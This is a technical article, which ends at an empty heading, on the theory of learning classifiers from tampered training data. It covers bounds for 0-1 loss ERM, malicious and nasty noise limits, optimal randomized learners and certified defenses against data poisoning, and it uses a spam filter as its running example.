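In this version, the learner's classifier cannot get a whole class wrong as long as the adversary alters fewer than half of the examples in each class. The perfect classifier then still gets more than half of each received class right, so at least one classifier meets the constraint. Any classifier the learner picks gets fewer than half of the received positive examples wrong, and the adversary replaced fewer than half of the clean ones, so the classifier must get some clean positive examples right. The same holds for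 the negative class.

No method that outputs a single linear classifier can do better than this limit. Suppose half of the spam messages in the received sample contain "invoice" once, the other half contain it three times, and the genuine messages contain it twice. The clean spam may all have contained the word once, with the adversary changing half of it to three, or the reverse. No linear filter on this count can flag both groups of spam without also flagging the genuine messages. If it flags only one group, it may miss all the clean spam.

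Below the limit, Park and colleagues prove that, with a total budget of k = α⁺ + α⁻,

$$e^+ \le \alpha^+ + \min\left(k,\ \frac{N^+-1}{2}\right), \qquad e^- \le \alpha^- + \min\left(k,\ \frac{N^--1}{2}\right)$$

Dividing each of these limits by the size of its class and taking the larger result gives the bound on V. In each minimum, k comes from the counting argument and the other term comes from the majority constraint, which allows at most (N − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, on a received class of size N. Park and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, meaning that some data set and attack reach it.

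With 75 spam and 25 genuine messages and α = (25, 0), the majority version misclassifies at most 25 + 25 = 50 of the clean spam messages (2/3) and at most 12 of the genuine ones (48%). Its error on either class is therefore at most 2/3, while plain ERM can misclassify every message in a class.

An example with two features shows how the error can reach 2/3. All 25 genuine messages are at one point inside a triangle, and the clean spam consists of 25 messages at corner A and 50 at corner B. The adversary moves 25 of the messages at B to corner C. No straight line can now separate the genuine mail from all three corners, so the best filter has to misclassify the 25 messages at one corner. If that corner is B, the filter misclassifies 50 of the 75 spam messages in the clean sample.

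This filter misclassifies half of the 100 clean messages, twice as many as a filter that flags everything would. The majority constraint improves the guarantee for the worse-off class, but the overall guarantee is still 2k/n, here 50%, so the constraint doesn't help a provider that mainly cares about total errors.

### With a single budget, the constraint makes no difference

The advantage of the majority constraint also depends on having separate budgets. Suppose the adversary can alter any k messages, whichever class they belong to. They do the most damage by spending the whole budget on the smaller class. Plain ERM can then lose that class once 2k reaches its size, and the majority version fails at exactly the same point. Below it, both versions guarantee a class error of at most

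$$\frac{2k}{\min(N^+, N^-)}$$

With 25 genuine messages and k = 12, this is 96% for both. The constraint improves the guarantee only if at least one class has a separate limit.

In both cases, the bound depends on the size of the smaller class rather than that of the whole sample. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of people that a classifier should treat equally. If one group is rare, even a very small amount of corruption can bias the classifier against it.

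Support vector machines can reach the same limit of half the smaller class if far-off examples cannot dominate the loss. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) studies a version that ignores a chosen share μ of the examples, those with the largest losses. It proves that, with suitable settings, tampering with a share μ of the data cannot make the classifier's weights grow without limit, provided that μ is less than half the smaller class's share of the sample. For 75 spam and 25 genuine messages, that allows 12 altered examples. However, a bound on the weights is a weaker guarantee than a bound on V, because a classifier with moderate weights can still be wrong. Ignoring examples also makes the loss non-convex, so training may not find the best solution.

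### The arrhythmia test

Park and colleagues tested the three methods on medical data, training linear classifiers to detect irregular heartbeats. They used only 20% of the training data (37 positive and 49 negative examples, with 60 features each) because the 0-1 methods took too much computation to run on all of it.

The point attack moved one negative example far from the rest of the data. The overlap attack altered 16 positive and 21 negative examples, about 43% of each class, and placed them exactly on top of examples from the other class. These examples were chosen at random, and the attack was repeated many times to find a damaging version. The table gives the worst class error on the clean sample, and its last column gives the proven bound for the majority version.

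| Altered examples (α⁺, α⁻) | Support vector machine | 0-1 ERM | 0-1 ERM with majority | Bound with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| (16, 21) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

One altered example made the support vector machine misclassify a whole class, while the 0-1 methods got only one of the 37 positive examples wrong. In the overlap attack, the majority version still got 15 of the 37 right. The true worst case for these data may be between 0.59 and 0.92, because a random search can miss the most damaging attack.

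The zeros in the first row are less impressive than they look. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, give a formula by Thomas Cover for the number of ways in which linear classifiers can label N points with D features. As a share of all possible labellings, it is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{D}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

provided that the points have no special alignment. For 86 points and 60 features, this is more than 99.9%. A linear classifier could almost certainly have sorted these patients perfectly even if their diagnoses had been random. The experiment illustrates the theorems, but it tells us almost nothing about how well the detectors would work on new patients.

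### From the clean sample to new cases

Park and colleagues link their metric to risk only informally, in an appendix. The gap Δ between risk and clean empirical risk completes the link, because it covers every classifier that the adversary can lead the learner to choose.

For class errors, we need a separate gap for each class. Write R⁻ for the probability that a classifier gets a fresh negative example wrong, and Δ⁻ for the largest gap between this probability and the error rate on the clean negative examples. For plain ERM,

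$$R^-(\hat h) \le \frac{\alpha^+ + 2\alpha^-}{N^-} + \Delta^-$$

Suppose the provider has 7,500 spam and 2,500 genuine messages and chooses among 1,000 rules, one of which is perfect. The adversary may alter any 100 messages. With 95% confidence, overall risk is at most 4.3%, with 2% from tampering and 2.3% from sampling. The bound on the error for genuine mail is 12.8%, with 8% from tampering and 4.8% from sampling. Both parts are larger because genuine mail is only a quarter of the sample.

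Park and colleagues also assume that some linear classifier classifies the clean sample perfectly. Plain ERM does not need this assumption. If the best classifier makes e errors on the clean sample, the counting argument still works, and the limits on e⁺ and e⁻ each grow by e.

The majority version is harder to apply. If one class is rare and looks much like the other, the classifier with the fewest errors may misclassify most of the rare class even without tampering. The constraint then excludes that classifier, and perhaps every other one. Park and colleagues suggest treating natural errors as if an attacker had caused them, but this quickly uses up the budget of a rare class.

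### The cost of minimising the 0-1 loss

The guarantees for the 0-1 loss require the learner to find the classifier with the fewest errors. He and Little present an exact method for linear classifiers whose running time grows roughly as N^(D+1) for N examples and D features. With 150 examples and three features, it takes 1.2 seconds in the worst case, and they estimate that an earlier method would take more than 300 years. But with 86 examples and 60 features, N^(D+1) is about 10¹¹⁸.

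When the number of features is small, exact minimisation is practical and can help even without an adversary. On a data set with 283 examples and three features, He and Little's method classified 77.0% of the training examples correctly, compared with 72.1% for a support vector machine.

Park and colleagues used integer programming, a general method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program has a variable for each example, which is either 0 or 1. Setting it to 1 allows the classifier to get that example wrong and adds one to the error count. The majority constraint limits how many of these variables can be 1 in each class.

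The program is again vulnerable to the one-message attack because a switch excuses an error only up to a fixed size, which Park and colleagues set at 1,000. In the spam example, a filter that sorts the clean mail correctly needs an allowance of at least 1,998 for the message with 1,000 copies of "invoice". The program would therefore flag everything, or have no solution if the majority constraint is included. The theorems still hold for exact 0-1 minimisation, but anyone using the program has to set the limit high enough for the received data or restrict the feature values beforehand.

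### What the ranking leaves out

Park and colleagues rank algorithms by the number of budget pairs (α⁺, α⁻) for which the guarantee is trivial (a bound of 1). With 75 positive and 25 negative examples, there are 1,976 possible pairs. With a convex loss, the guarantee is nontrivial for only one pair, the one in which the adversary alters nothing. By the exact conditions above, it is nontrivial for 169 pairs with plain ERM using the 0-1 loss, and for 494 with the majority version.

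This ranking treats every bound below 1 as equally good. For budgets of (37, 12), the majority version counts as resilient even though its bound of 74/75 means it might get only one of the 75 positive examples right. The ranking also gives every pair of budgets the same weight, regardless of how likely it is that an attacker could alter that many examples.

Confusing class error with overall error can also make a guarantee look worse than it is. Park and colleagues compare their bound with a 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which implies that a learner can guarantee 90% accuracy for every distribution only if the tampering rate is below about 9.1%. In their example, 10 of the 50 examples in each class are altered, a rate of 20%. Their bound on the class error is 30/50 = 0.6, from which they conclude that accuracy on the clean sample is at least 40%.

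However, the two classes cannot both have an error of 60%. The adversary altered 20 examples in total, so the classifier makes at most 40 errors on the 100 clean examples, for an overall accuracy of at least 60%. Plain ERM has the same guarantee because the majority constraint does not affect the bound at these budgets.

The theorem of Kearns and Li implies that no learner can guarantee an error below 25% when the tampering rate is 20%, although Park and colleagues also write that the theorem gives no information about accuracy at rates above 9.1%. The same formula applies at both rates.

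## The lowest error any learner can guarantee

The 25% limit that follows from Kearns and Li's theorem applies to every learning algorithm, however much data and computing time it has. We can use limits like this to see how much any algorithm could improve on ERM. The tampering term in ERM's bound is already the best possible if the classifier must give each message a fixed answer. Allowing the classifier to answer with a probability can shrink the term by a quarter to a half, depending on what the adversary can do.

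These results assume the realisable setting, in which the class contains a perfect rule c*. The error rates exclude sampling error, which vanishes as the sample grows.

### Who picks the examples

| Model | Who picks the examples to corrupt | How many | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | chance | random, ηn on average | message and label |
| Nasty noise | the adversary, after reading the sample | random, ηn on average | message and label |
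| Label-only nasty noise | the adversary, after reading the sample | random, ηn on average | label |
| Fixed budget | the adversary, after reading the sample | at most k = ηn | message and label |

Under malicious noise, the examples arrive one at a time. With probability 1 − η, the learner receives a clean example (x, c*(x)) with x drawn from D. With probability η, the adversary supplies a pair (x′, y′) of its choice.

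Under nasty noise, the number of replaced examples must follow the binomial distribution with n trials and probability η, but the adversary may make that number depend on the contents of the sample. Bshouty and colleagues also defined the label-only version, which they call nasty classification noise.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the fixed-budget adversary "bounded contamination" and treats it as a form of nasty noise. A nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one by choosing at random which examples to corrupt, so learning under nasty noise is at least as hard as learning under malicious noise at the same rate.

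### Two filters that no sample can tell apart

Suppose that identical copies of a newsletter make up a share 2η of all mail. The class contains two filters that differ only in whether they flag the newsletter, and either could be the true rule.

The adversary flips the label of each copy of the newsletter in the clean sample independently with probability 1/2. Each example is a copy of the newsletter with probability 2η, so the adversary flips its label with probability η. The number of flips therefore follows the binomial distribution that nasty noise allows.

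In the received sample, the newsletter's labels are fair coin tosses whichever filter is right, so even an infinite sample would contain no information about the true label. A deterministic classifier must either flag the newsletter or let it through, and the wrong choice gives it a risk of at least 2η. Whatever rule the learner uses, it makes the wrong choice with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. Therefore, no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee a risk below 2η with probability greater than 1/2.

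This is how Bshouty and colleagues proved the 2η limit. The adversary in the proof only flips labels, so the limit also holds for label-only tampering. It holds even if the learner knows D, because D is the same in both cases.

With a fixed budget, the adversary needs a small safety margin. If it can change 100 of 10,000 messages and a newsletter makes up 1.6% of mail, the coin tosses result in 80 flips on average, and in more than 100 only about 1% of the time. Deterministic classifiers cannot reliably get their error below 1.6% here, while the tampering term in ERM's bound is 2%.

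### Kearns and Li's limit for malicious noise

A malicious adversary cannot flip the labels on the newsletters in the sample. They can only plant extra copies with the wrong label. If the newsletter makes up a share p of real mail, correctly labelled copies make up (1 − η)p of the received sample, and planted copies make up η. The labels look like fair coin tosses when these shares are equal:

$$(1-\eta)\,p = \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

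A deterministic classifier then errs with probability η/(1 − η) in one of the two cases, which is the 25% error at a tampering rate of 20%. Solving for η gives ε/(1 + ε) as the highest tampering rate at which a learner can guarantee an error of ε. For ε = 10%, this rate is 9.1%.

Just below that threshold, learning is possible but takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples at a distance Δ below the threshold. For ε = 10% and the 50-word filter with d = 51, that is about 6,000 examples at one percentage point below the threshold and about 150,000 at a tenth of a point, up to a constant factor.

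ERM reaches Kearns and Li's limit. The true rule can misclassify only the planted examples, so it makes at most about ηn errors on the received sample, and the rule ERM chooses makes no more. Even if all of those errors fall on the (1 − η)n clean examples, the error rate among them is at most η/(1 − η). The clean examples are still a fair sample of real mail because chance decided which ones stayed clean.

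ERM's 2k/n term also matches the limit for nasty noise. ERM is therefore optimal among learners that output deterministic classifiers, whether the noise is malicious, nasty or label-only, and it does not require knowledge of the type or amount of noise.

### Answering with a probability

The newsletter attack works because a deterministic classifier must give every copy the same label. A filter that flags each copy with probability 1/2 gets half of them wrong on average, whether or not the newsletter is spam, so its risk is η instead of 2η.

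Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and four co-authors studied such randomised classifiers in 1999 and proved that under malicious noise no learner can guarantee an error below half of Kearns and Li's limit. Their own learner could approach half the limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample of reasonable size, it reached 6/7 of the limit, and they asked whether this gap could be closed. Blanc closed it in April 2026 and also found the best possible rates for the other models. The table gives these rates for η = 10%.

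| Tampering | Best deterministic classifier | At η = 10% | Best randomised classifier | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, D unknown | 2η | 20% | 1.5η | 15% |
| Nasty noise, D known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Label-only nasty noise | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

The risk of a randomised classifier is the probability of an error over both the fresh message and the classifier's own coin tosses.

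### How the optimal learner works

The label is +1 for spam and −1 for not spam. Blanc's classifier gives each message x a score h(x) between −1 and 1 and flags it as spam with probability (1 + h(x))/2.

The learner does not know which examples the adversary planted, so it has to allow for every rule c in the class being the true one. Blanc measures how badly the classifier would do in that case with the loss

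$$\ell_S(c,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[c(x_i)\,y_i\,\big(2 - h(x_i)\,y_i\big) - h(x_i)\,y_i\Big]$$

This is simpler than it looks. On an example where c matches the received label, the term in brackets is four times the probability that the classifier gets the label wrong. Where c does not match the label, the term is −2, whatever the classifier does. The loss is therefore at most zero exactly when

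$$\text{expected errors of the classifier where } c \text{ is right} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{number of examples where } c \text{ is wrong}\big)$$

Suppose the classifier satisfies this for every rule, including the true rule c*. Since c* is wrong on at most ηn of the received examples, the classifier makes at most ηn/2 errors on the examples where c* is right. Those examples include all (1 − η)n clean ones, so the classifier's error rate on clean examples is at most η/(2(1 − η)).

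We still need to show that a single classifier can satisfy the condition for all rules at once. We can treat this as a game in which the learner picks a classifier and an opponent picks a rule to make the loss as large as possible. The loss is linear in each player's choice, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem it is enough to find, for each probability distribution over the rules, a classifier whose average loss is at most zero. This is much easier because the learner can see the distribution before choosing a classifier.

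Let t be the average vote of the rules on a message, from −1 if all of them let it through to 1 if all of them flag it. Blanc shows that a score of g(t) works if

$$\frac{2t}{1+t} \;\le\; g(t) \;\le\; \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

For example, if rules with 60% of the total weight flag a message, then t = 0.2 and the classifier should flag it with a probability between 67% and 75%. This is higher than the probability that a single randomly drawn rule would flag it, but lower than that of a majority vote, which would always flag it.

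Drawing a few rules at random and letting them vote has this effect. When the rules are almost evenly split, the two inequalities require the classifier to double the majority's lead. A vote among three draws multiplies a small lead by 1.5, five draws by 1.875 and seven by about 2.19. Blanc's classifier uses a vote among seven draws with probability 16/19 and a single draw otherwise, so the factor is exactly 2. It flags the message in the example with probability 69%. Because at most seven rules vote, the VC dimension grows only by a constant factor, and a sample proportional to d/ε² brings the error to within ε of the optimum.

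To find the right distribution over rules, the algorithm starts with any one rule. In each round, it looks for the rule with the largest loss against the current classifier. Finding this rule is an ERM problem on the received sample, except that each example has a weight between 1 and 3, with the largest weights on examples the current classifier gets wrong. If the largest loss is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it shifts some probability to the rule it found and starts another round. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε.

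### Why drawing a single rule is not enough

Blanc shows with a small example that simpler classifiers, which draw one rule from the class for each message and follow it, cannot reach the optimal rates.

Suppose there are ten possible messages and ten rules, each of which flags exactly one of the messages. The received sample contains all ten messages equally often, all labeled "not spam". If 10% of the sample is malicious, any of the ten rules could be the true one, because the message that rule flags may never occur in real mail and the adversary may have planted every copy.

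Any mixture gives at least one rule a weight of at most 10%. If that rule is the true one, then at least 90% of the time the mixture follows another rule, which wrongly flags one of the nine real messages. The error is then at least 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%, well above the optimum of 5.6%. By contrast, a vote among three different rules flags nothing, because no message gets more than one vote, so it makes no errors on real mail.

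### The cost of missing mail

The learner for malicious noise also reaches an error of 1.5η under nasty noise. Its classifier still makes at most ηn/2 errors on the examples the adversary left alone, but it may also be wrong about all of the clean examples the adversary removed, of which there are up to ηn.

No learner that has to work for every distribution can do better. Suppose that η is 10%, that real mail consists of newsletter A (10%), newsletter B (10%) and thousands of rare messages, and that the class includes a classifier for every way of labelling these messages. The adversary removes nearly all copies of B, gives the few that remain the wrong label, and replaces the removed copies with wrongly labelled copies of A.

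The labels on A now look like coin tosses, so the learner can't avoid getting half of A's copies wrong, which adds 5% to its error. Newsletter B looks like any other rare message with a consistent label. Nearly all such labels are correct, so the learner follows B's label and gets B wrong, which adds another 10%. The total error is 15%, or 1.5η.

A learner that knew the distribution of real mail would notice that B is missing. Blanc's learner for this case calculates how much the adversary must have changed if a given rule c were true. For any type of message, described by a function f that is 1 for messages of that type, the changed share must be at least about

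$$\Pr_{S'}\big[c(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(x)=1\big] \;-\; \Pr_{D}\big[f(x)=1\big]$$

For example, suppose that some type of message makes up 4% of real mail but 10% of the received sample, and that c misclassifies messages of other types that make up 5% of the sample. If c is the true rule, the adversary must have changed at least 11% of the examples.

Blanc proves that there is always a classifier that disagrees with each rule on no more mail than the largest such estimate for that rule. For the true rule, the estimate cannot exceed the tampering rate η, so the classifier's risk is at most η.

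The learner can use a sample of untampered, unlabelled mail instead of a formula for D. A mail provider has plenty of unlabelled mail, but it would need a source that the adversary cannot influence. Blanc leaves open whether this learner can run efficiently with ERM as a subroutine.

If the adversary can only flip labels, all the original messages stay in the sample and the optimal rate is again η. This case needs a different learner, because no single algorithm can be optimal for both label-only and malicious noise. Suppose the sample consists of copies of one message, two thirds of them labeled "spam". If the message really is spam, malicious noise at a rate of one third could have produced the sample, and the optimal guarantee of 25% error requires flagging the message at least 75% of the time. If the message is not spam, flipping two thirds of the labels could have produced the sample,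 and the label-only guarantee allows flagging the message at most 67% of the time.

### When no message is frequent

A provider may not want a filter that flags a message one day and lets the same message through the next. It can make the filter deterministic by fixing all the coin tosses in advance, using a secret random function that maps the text of each message to its coin toss.

Blanc proves that this adds at most a constant times

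$$\sqrt{p_{\max}\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

to the error, where p_max is the probability of the most common message. If no message makes up more than a millionth of all mail, the square root is about 0.17 percentage points at 95% confidence. The fixed tosses for millions of different messages average out, so the deterministic filter does about as well as the randomised one.

Averaging fails only for frequent messages. In the newsletter attack, a single toss determines how a share 2η of all mail is classified. Frequent messages are therefore the only reason deterministic classifiers cannot beat 2η. Blanc points out that a learner could memorise the labels of such messages. The adversary may have flipped those labels, so the provider would have to check them by hand, but there are few of them.

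### When no rule is perfect

Randomised classifiers have less of an advantage on real mail because real mail is not realisable. If the best rule errs on a share r of real mail, ERM guarantees a risk of at most 2η + r.

For Blanc's seven-vote learner, the same counting argument gives a weaker result. The best rule may get a share η + r of the received sample wrong, so the classifier may err on half that share among the examples the rule gets right. It may also err on every example the adversary replaced and every example the best rule naturally gets wrong. These errors add up to a bound of 1.5(η + r).

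This beats ERM's bound only if r is smaller than η. With a tampering rate of 1% and a best rule that errs on 10% of mail, the error bound is 12% for ERM and 16.5% for the randomised classifier. Randomising therefore helps most when the task is easy and tampering is the main source of error.

### What fast learners can guarantee

Most of Blanc's learners call ERM repeatedly, so they are as intractable as ERM for rich classes. Servedio points out that a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn any Boolean circuit of moderate size, but that finding a circuit that fits them may be computationally infeasible. Klivans and colleagues cite strong evidence that no fast algorithm can learn even linear classifiers from noisy data under every distribution.

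Without assumptions about D, fast learners tolerate only low tampering rates. Kearns and Li found a method that works with any fast learner for clean data. If the learner needs b clean examples, the method tolerates malicious noise at a rate on the order of (ln b)/b, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* explains. For b = 1,000, the rate is about 0.7%. At this rate, a batch of b examples has about a 1/b chance of containing no planted ones. The method therefore trains the learner on each of several times b batches, at least one of which is probably clean, and keeps the classifier that does best on further data.

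For linear classifiers with m features and a target error of ε, Kearns and Li's fast method tolerates a tampering rate proportional to ε/m, while ERM tolerates nearly ε. With 50 features and a target error of 5%, the fast method tolerates a rate on the order of 0.1%.

Researchers have closed most of this gap by assuming that the clean inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, usually a log-concave one, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Such a distribution has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Normal, exponential and logistic distributions are all log-concave.

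*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) gave the first fast algorithm for log-concave inputs. The table shows how the tolerated noise rate has grown since Kearns and Li, based on the history in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021). The table leaves out constant factors, and the results that assume a distribution are for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

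| Year | Distribution of clean inputs | Malicious noise rate tolerated by a fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | any | ε/m |
| 2005 | uniform on a sphere | ε/m^(1/4) |
| 2009 | uniform on a sphere | ε²/log(m/ε) |
| 2009 | log-concave | ε³/log²(m/ε) |
| 2017 | log-concave | ε |

The 2017 result by Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long matches the limit for all learners up to a constant factor. In each phase, their algorithm keeps only the examples in a band around the current boundary, gives less weight to suspicious ones and minimises the hinge loss over classifiers close to the current one. It then halves the width of the band.

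The band explains why the tolerated rate is proportional to ε. A band of width b contains a share of the clean examples roughly proportional to b, but the adversary can place all the planted ones inside it. Planted examples may therefore make up about η/b of the band. In the last phase, b is about ε, so the clean examples remain a clear majority only if η is a small fraction of ε.

Shen proves that this algorithm needs a number of examples roughly proportional to m/ε, whereas the original analysis needed a number that grew with m³. The proof extends to nasty noise only if the learner can request a new batch of data in each phase, so it does not cover a provider that has one fixed sample.

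### The newest results

A guarantee that is optimal up to a constant can still be as weak as 20η or 50η. Klivans and colleagues achieve the optimal guarantee for deterministic classifiers, 2η plus any chosen ε, without solving the ERM problem. Their learner first removes outliers and then fits a polynomial to the labels. It works for any class that low-degree polynomials can approximate well, under a wide range of distributions, including all log-concave ones and those with independent yes/no features. The learner must know the distribution or be able to sample from it.

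Before this result, researchers widely believed that such approximations helped only against wrong labels. For a fixed ε, the new learner takes about as long as the best methods for label noise, which can still be very long. If the true rule flags a message only when k linear conditions all hold, the running time with m normally distributed features is m to a power proportional to log k.

Two papers from November 2025 deal with linear classifiers on yes/no features, such as whether a word occurs in a message. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* presents a method whose running time grows only polynomially in the number of features and the accuracy required. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* needs only mild assumptions about the distribution, but it compares the learner with an easier benchmark, the best classifier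 on slightly perturbed inputs.

A spam filter's threshold is rarely zero, so its boundary does not usually pass through the origin. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (November 2026) covers this case for adversarial label noise, where some labels are wrong but the messages are unaltered. It guarantees, in polynomial time, an error within a constant factor of the best linear classifier's for every log-concave distribution. The previous guarantee for such distributions grew roughly with the square root of the best error, so if the best error was 1%, the guarantee could be something like 10%.

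In 2024, Shen proved that the reweighted hinge loss can tolerate a fixed rate of tampering. This rate seems to exceed Kearns and Li's limit, because it does not shrink with the target error. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the result to filters in which only s of the m features matter. The amount of data needed then depends mainly on s², so a filter that uses 20 words out of 50,000 can learn from far fewer than 50,000 messages.

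There is no contradiction, because both results assume a margin and many clean examples close to nearly every input. The newsletter attack works only if there are enough planted examples to match the number of messages in a disputed group. Under these assumptions, any disputed group is too large for that.

### When nasty noise is harder for fast learners

Many of the fast algorithms were designed for malicious noise, but a fixed budget is closer to nasty noise. Whether the algorithms' guarantees still hold under a fixed budget depends on what the learner may assume about D.

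If the learner has to work for every distribution, they do. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* proves that any fast learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into a fast learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about

$$\tau(1-\eta) + \eta$$

The extra η accounts for the examples that a nasty adversary can remove. At a noise rate of 10%, Kearns and Li's 11.1% becomes 20%, and Blanc's 5.6% becomes 15%. Both match the optimum for nasty noise, so no conversion could add less error. Kearns and Li's method of training on many small batches also carries over to nasty noise.

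If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that fast learners can tolerate can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography relies on them. For any number r, there is a class that a fast learner can learn to high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate η, but no fast learner can reach even 51% accuracy on that class with nasty noise at rate η/r.

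Roughly speaking, the labels of a small share of inputs encode a secret key, and without the key all the other labels look random. A nasty adversary can use its whole budget to corrupt the inputs that encode the key. A malicious adversary can only add copies of these inputs with the opposite label. When the same input appears with both labels, at least one label must be false, which helps the learner recover the key.

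This class was built to prove a theorem, and many practical learners never use such clues. The paper studies algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label does not change their output. These include every method that uses the labels only through averages of the form g(x)·y. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η under some distribution, then some fast learner tolerates nasty noise at any fixed rate below η/2 under the same distribution.

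The factor of two arises because the adversary needs two malicious changes to imitate one nasty change. To replace (x, y) with (x′, y′), it plants (x′, y′) and a copy of x with the opposite label, which cancels the original. A mail provider whose learner belongs to this group and tolerates 10% malicious noise can therefore expect a guarantee against nearly 5% nasty noise. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on this factor.

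## Removing outliers first: bounds for filtered training

The fast learners above are specialised algorithms. A more common approach is to remove outliers and train an ordinary support vector machine on the rest. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to compute a bound for this approach on a given data set, under two assumptions. The adversary adds k examples to a clean sample of n but cannot change the existing ones. A spammer can add examples this way by opening accounts.

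### How a filter limits the damage

The provider chooses a feasible set F, discards every example outside it, and picks the linear classifier with the lowest total hinge loss on the rest. Without a filter, a single message with 1,000 copies of "invoice" can outweigh all the others. Filtering limits the loss on any inserted example to the highest loss an example in F can have.

Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the hinge loss of the classifier with weights θ on one example, L(θ) for its average over the n clean examples, and A for the inserted examples that pass the filter. If the filter keeps all the clean examples, the learner minimises

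$$T(\theta, A) = L(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in A} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Call its choice θ̂. With η = k/n,

$$\begin{aligned}
L(\hat\theta) &\le T(\hat\theta, A) && \text{(losses are never negative)}\\
&= \min_\theta T(\theta, A) && \text{(}\hat\theta\text{ minimises the total)}\\
&\le \max_{A'}\min_\theta T(\theta, A') && \text{(}A\text{ is one of the adversary's options)}\\
&\le \min_\theta \max_{A'} T(\theta, A') && \text{(the adversary now moves second)}\\
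&= \min_\theta \Big[L(\theta) + \eta \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Swapping the maximum and the minimum lets the adversary see the classifier before choosing the examples, which can only help them. Against a known classifier, their best choice is to insert k copies of the example in F with the largest loss.

The clean data are the 75 spam messages that contain "invoice" once and the 25 genuine ones that contain it twice. The provider discards any message with more than four copies of the word, and the adversary inserts three messages. The score 3 − 2x has no loss on the clean messages. Its largest loss in the feasible set is 6, on a message with four copies labelled "spam". The bound is therefore 0.03 × 6 = 0.18. Every wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained filter misclassifies at most 18 of the 100 clean messages. Choosing the classifier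 with the fewest errors would guarantee at most three, but the hinge loss is far easier to minimise.

### Computing the bound and a matching attack

Any θ gives a valid bound, so the provider only has to search for a good one. Write U(θ) for the expression in square brackets. Steinhardt and colleagues minimise it with a form of online gradient descent:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Find the example in F with the largest loss under the current weights, and record U(θ).
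3. Add this example to a list. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L(θ) plus η times the loss on the example, and keep their length below a limit ρ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has k examples.

The smallest recorded value, U*, is the upper bound. The list of k examples is a candidate attack. The provider can insert them, train a classifier and measure the resulting training loss.

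The gap between the two numbers depends on the regret of the search, which is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single θ in hindsight. Averaged over the k rounds, the loss of a single θ is exactly its training loss on the clean data plus the list. It follows that

$$U^* - \min_\theta T(\theta, A) \le \frac{\text{Regret}(k)}{k}$$

For convex losses and suitable step sizes, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so the attack nearly reaches the bound with enough inserted examples.

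This guarantee bounds training loss, not test error. If the classifier fits the inserted examples badly, part of the training loss comes from them, and the loss on clean data is lower than the bound. Computing the bound also requires the clean sample, which a provider under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the calculation for testing a filter at the design stage, on data known to be clean.

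### Images resist, text does not

Their experiments combine two filters. The sphere filter discards examples too far from the centroid, or average, of their class. The slab filter measures the distance only along the line between the two centroids. With μ_y for the centroid of class y, an example has to satisfy

$$\|x-\mu_y\| \le r_y \quad\text{and}\quad |\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

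The first experiments used the true centroids, which an adversary cannot influence. The data came from MNIST (handwritten digits, here only ones and sevens), Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish that a neural network had turned into 2,048 numbers each) and IMDB (25,000 reviews with 89,527 different words).

| Data | Inserted, as a share of clean data | Error without tampering | Upper bound | Error under the best attack found |
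|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 against 7 | 30% | 1% | 7% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | 10% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | far above the attack | 23% |

The inserted MNIST images make up 23% of the received sample. At that rate, Kearns and Li's theorem rules out a guarantee below 30% for deterministic classifiers that must work for every distribution. The 7% certificate can be lower because it covers a single data set, in which the classes are far apart and the filter tightly restricts what the adversary can insert.

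The IMDB reviews have many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the centroids apart. The bound for text is also loose because word counts must be whole numbers, and finding the worst whole-number example is slow. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore allowed fractions when computing the upper bound, which keeps it valid but raises it. They then rounded the attack's word counts to whole numbers, which weakened the attack.

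### When the adversary can move the filter

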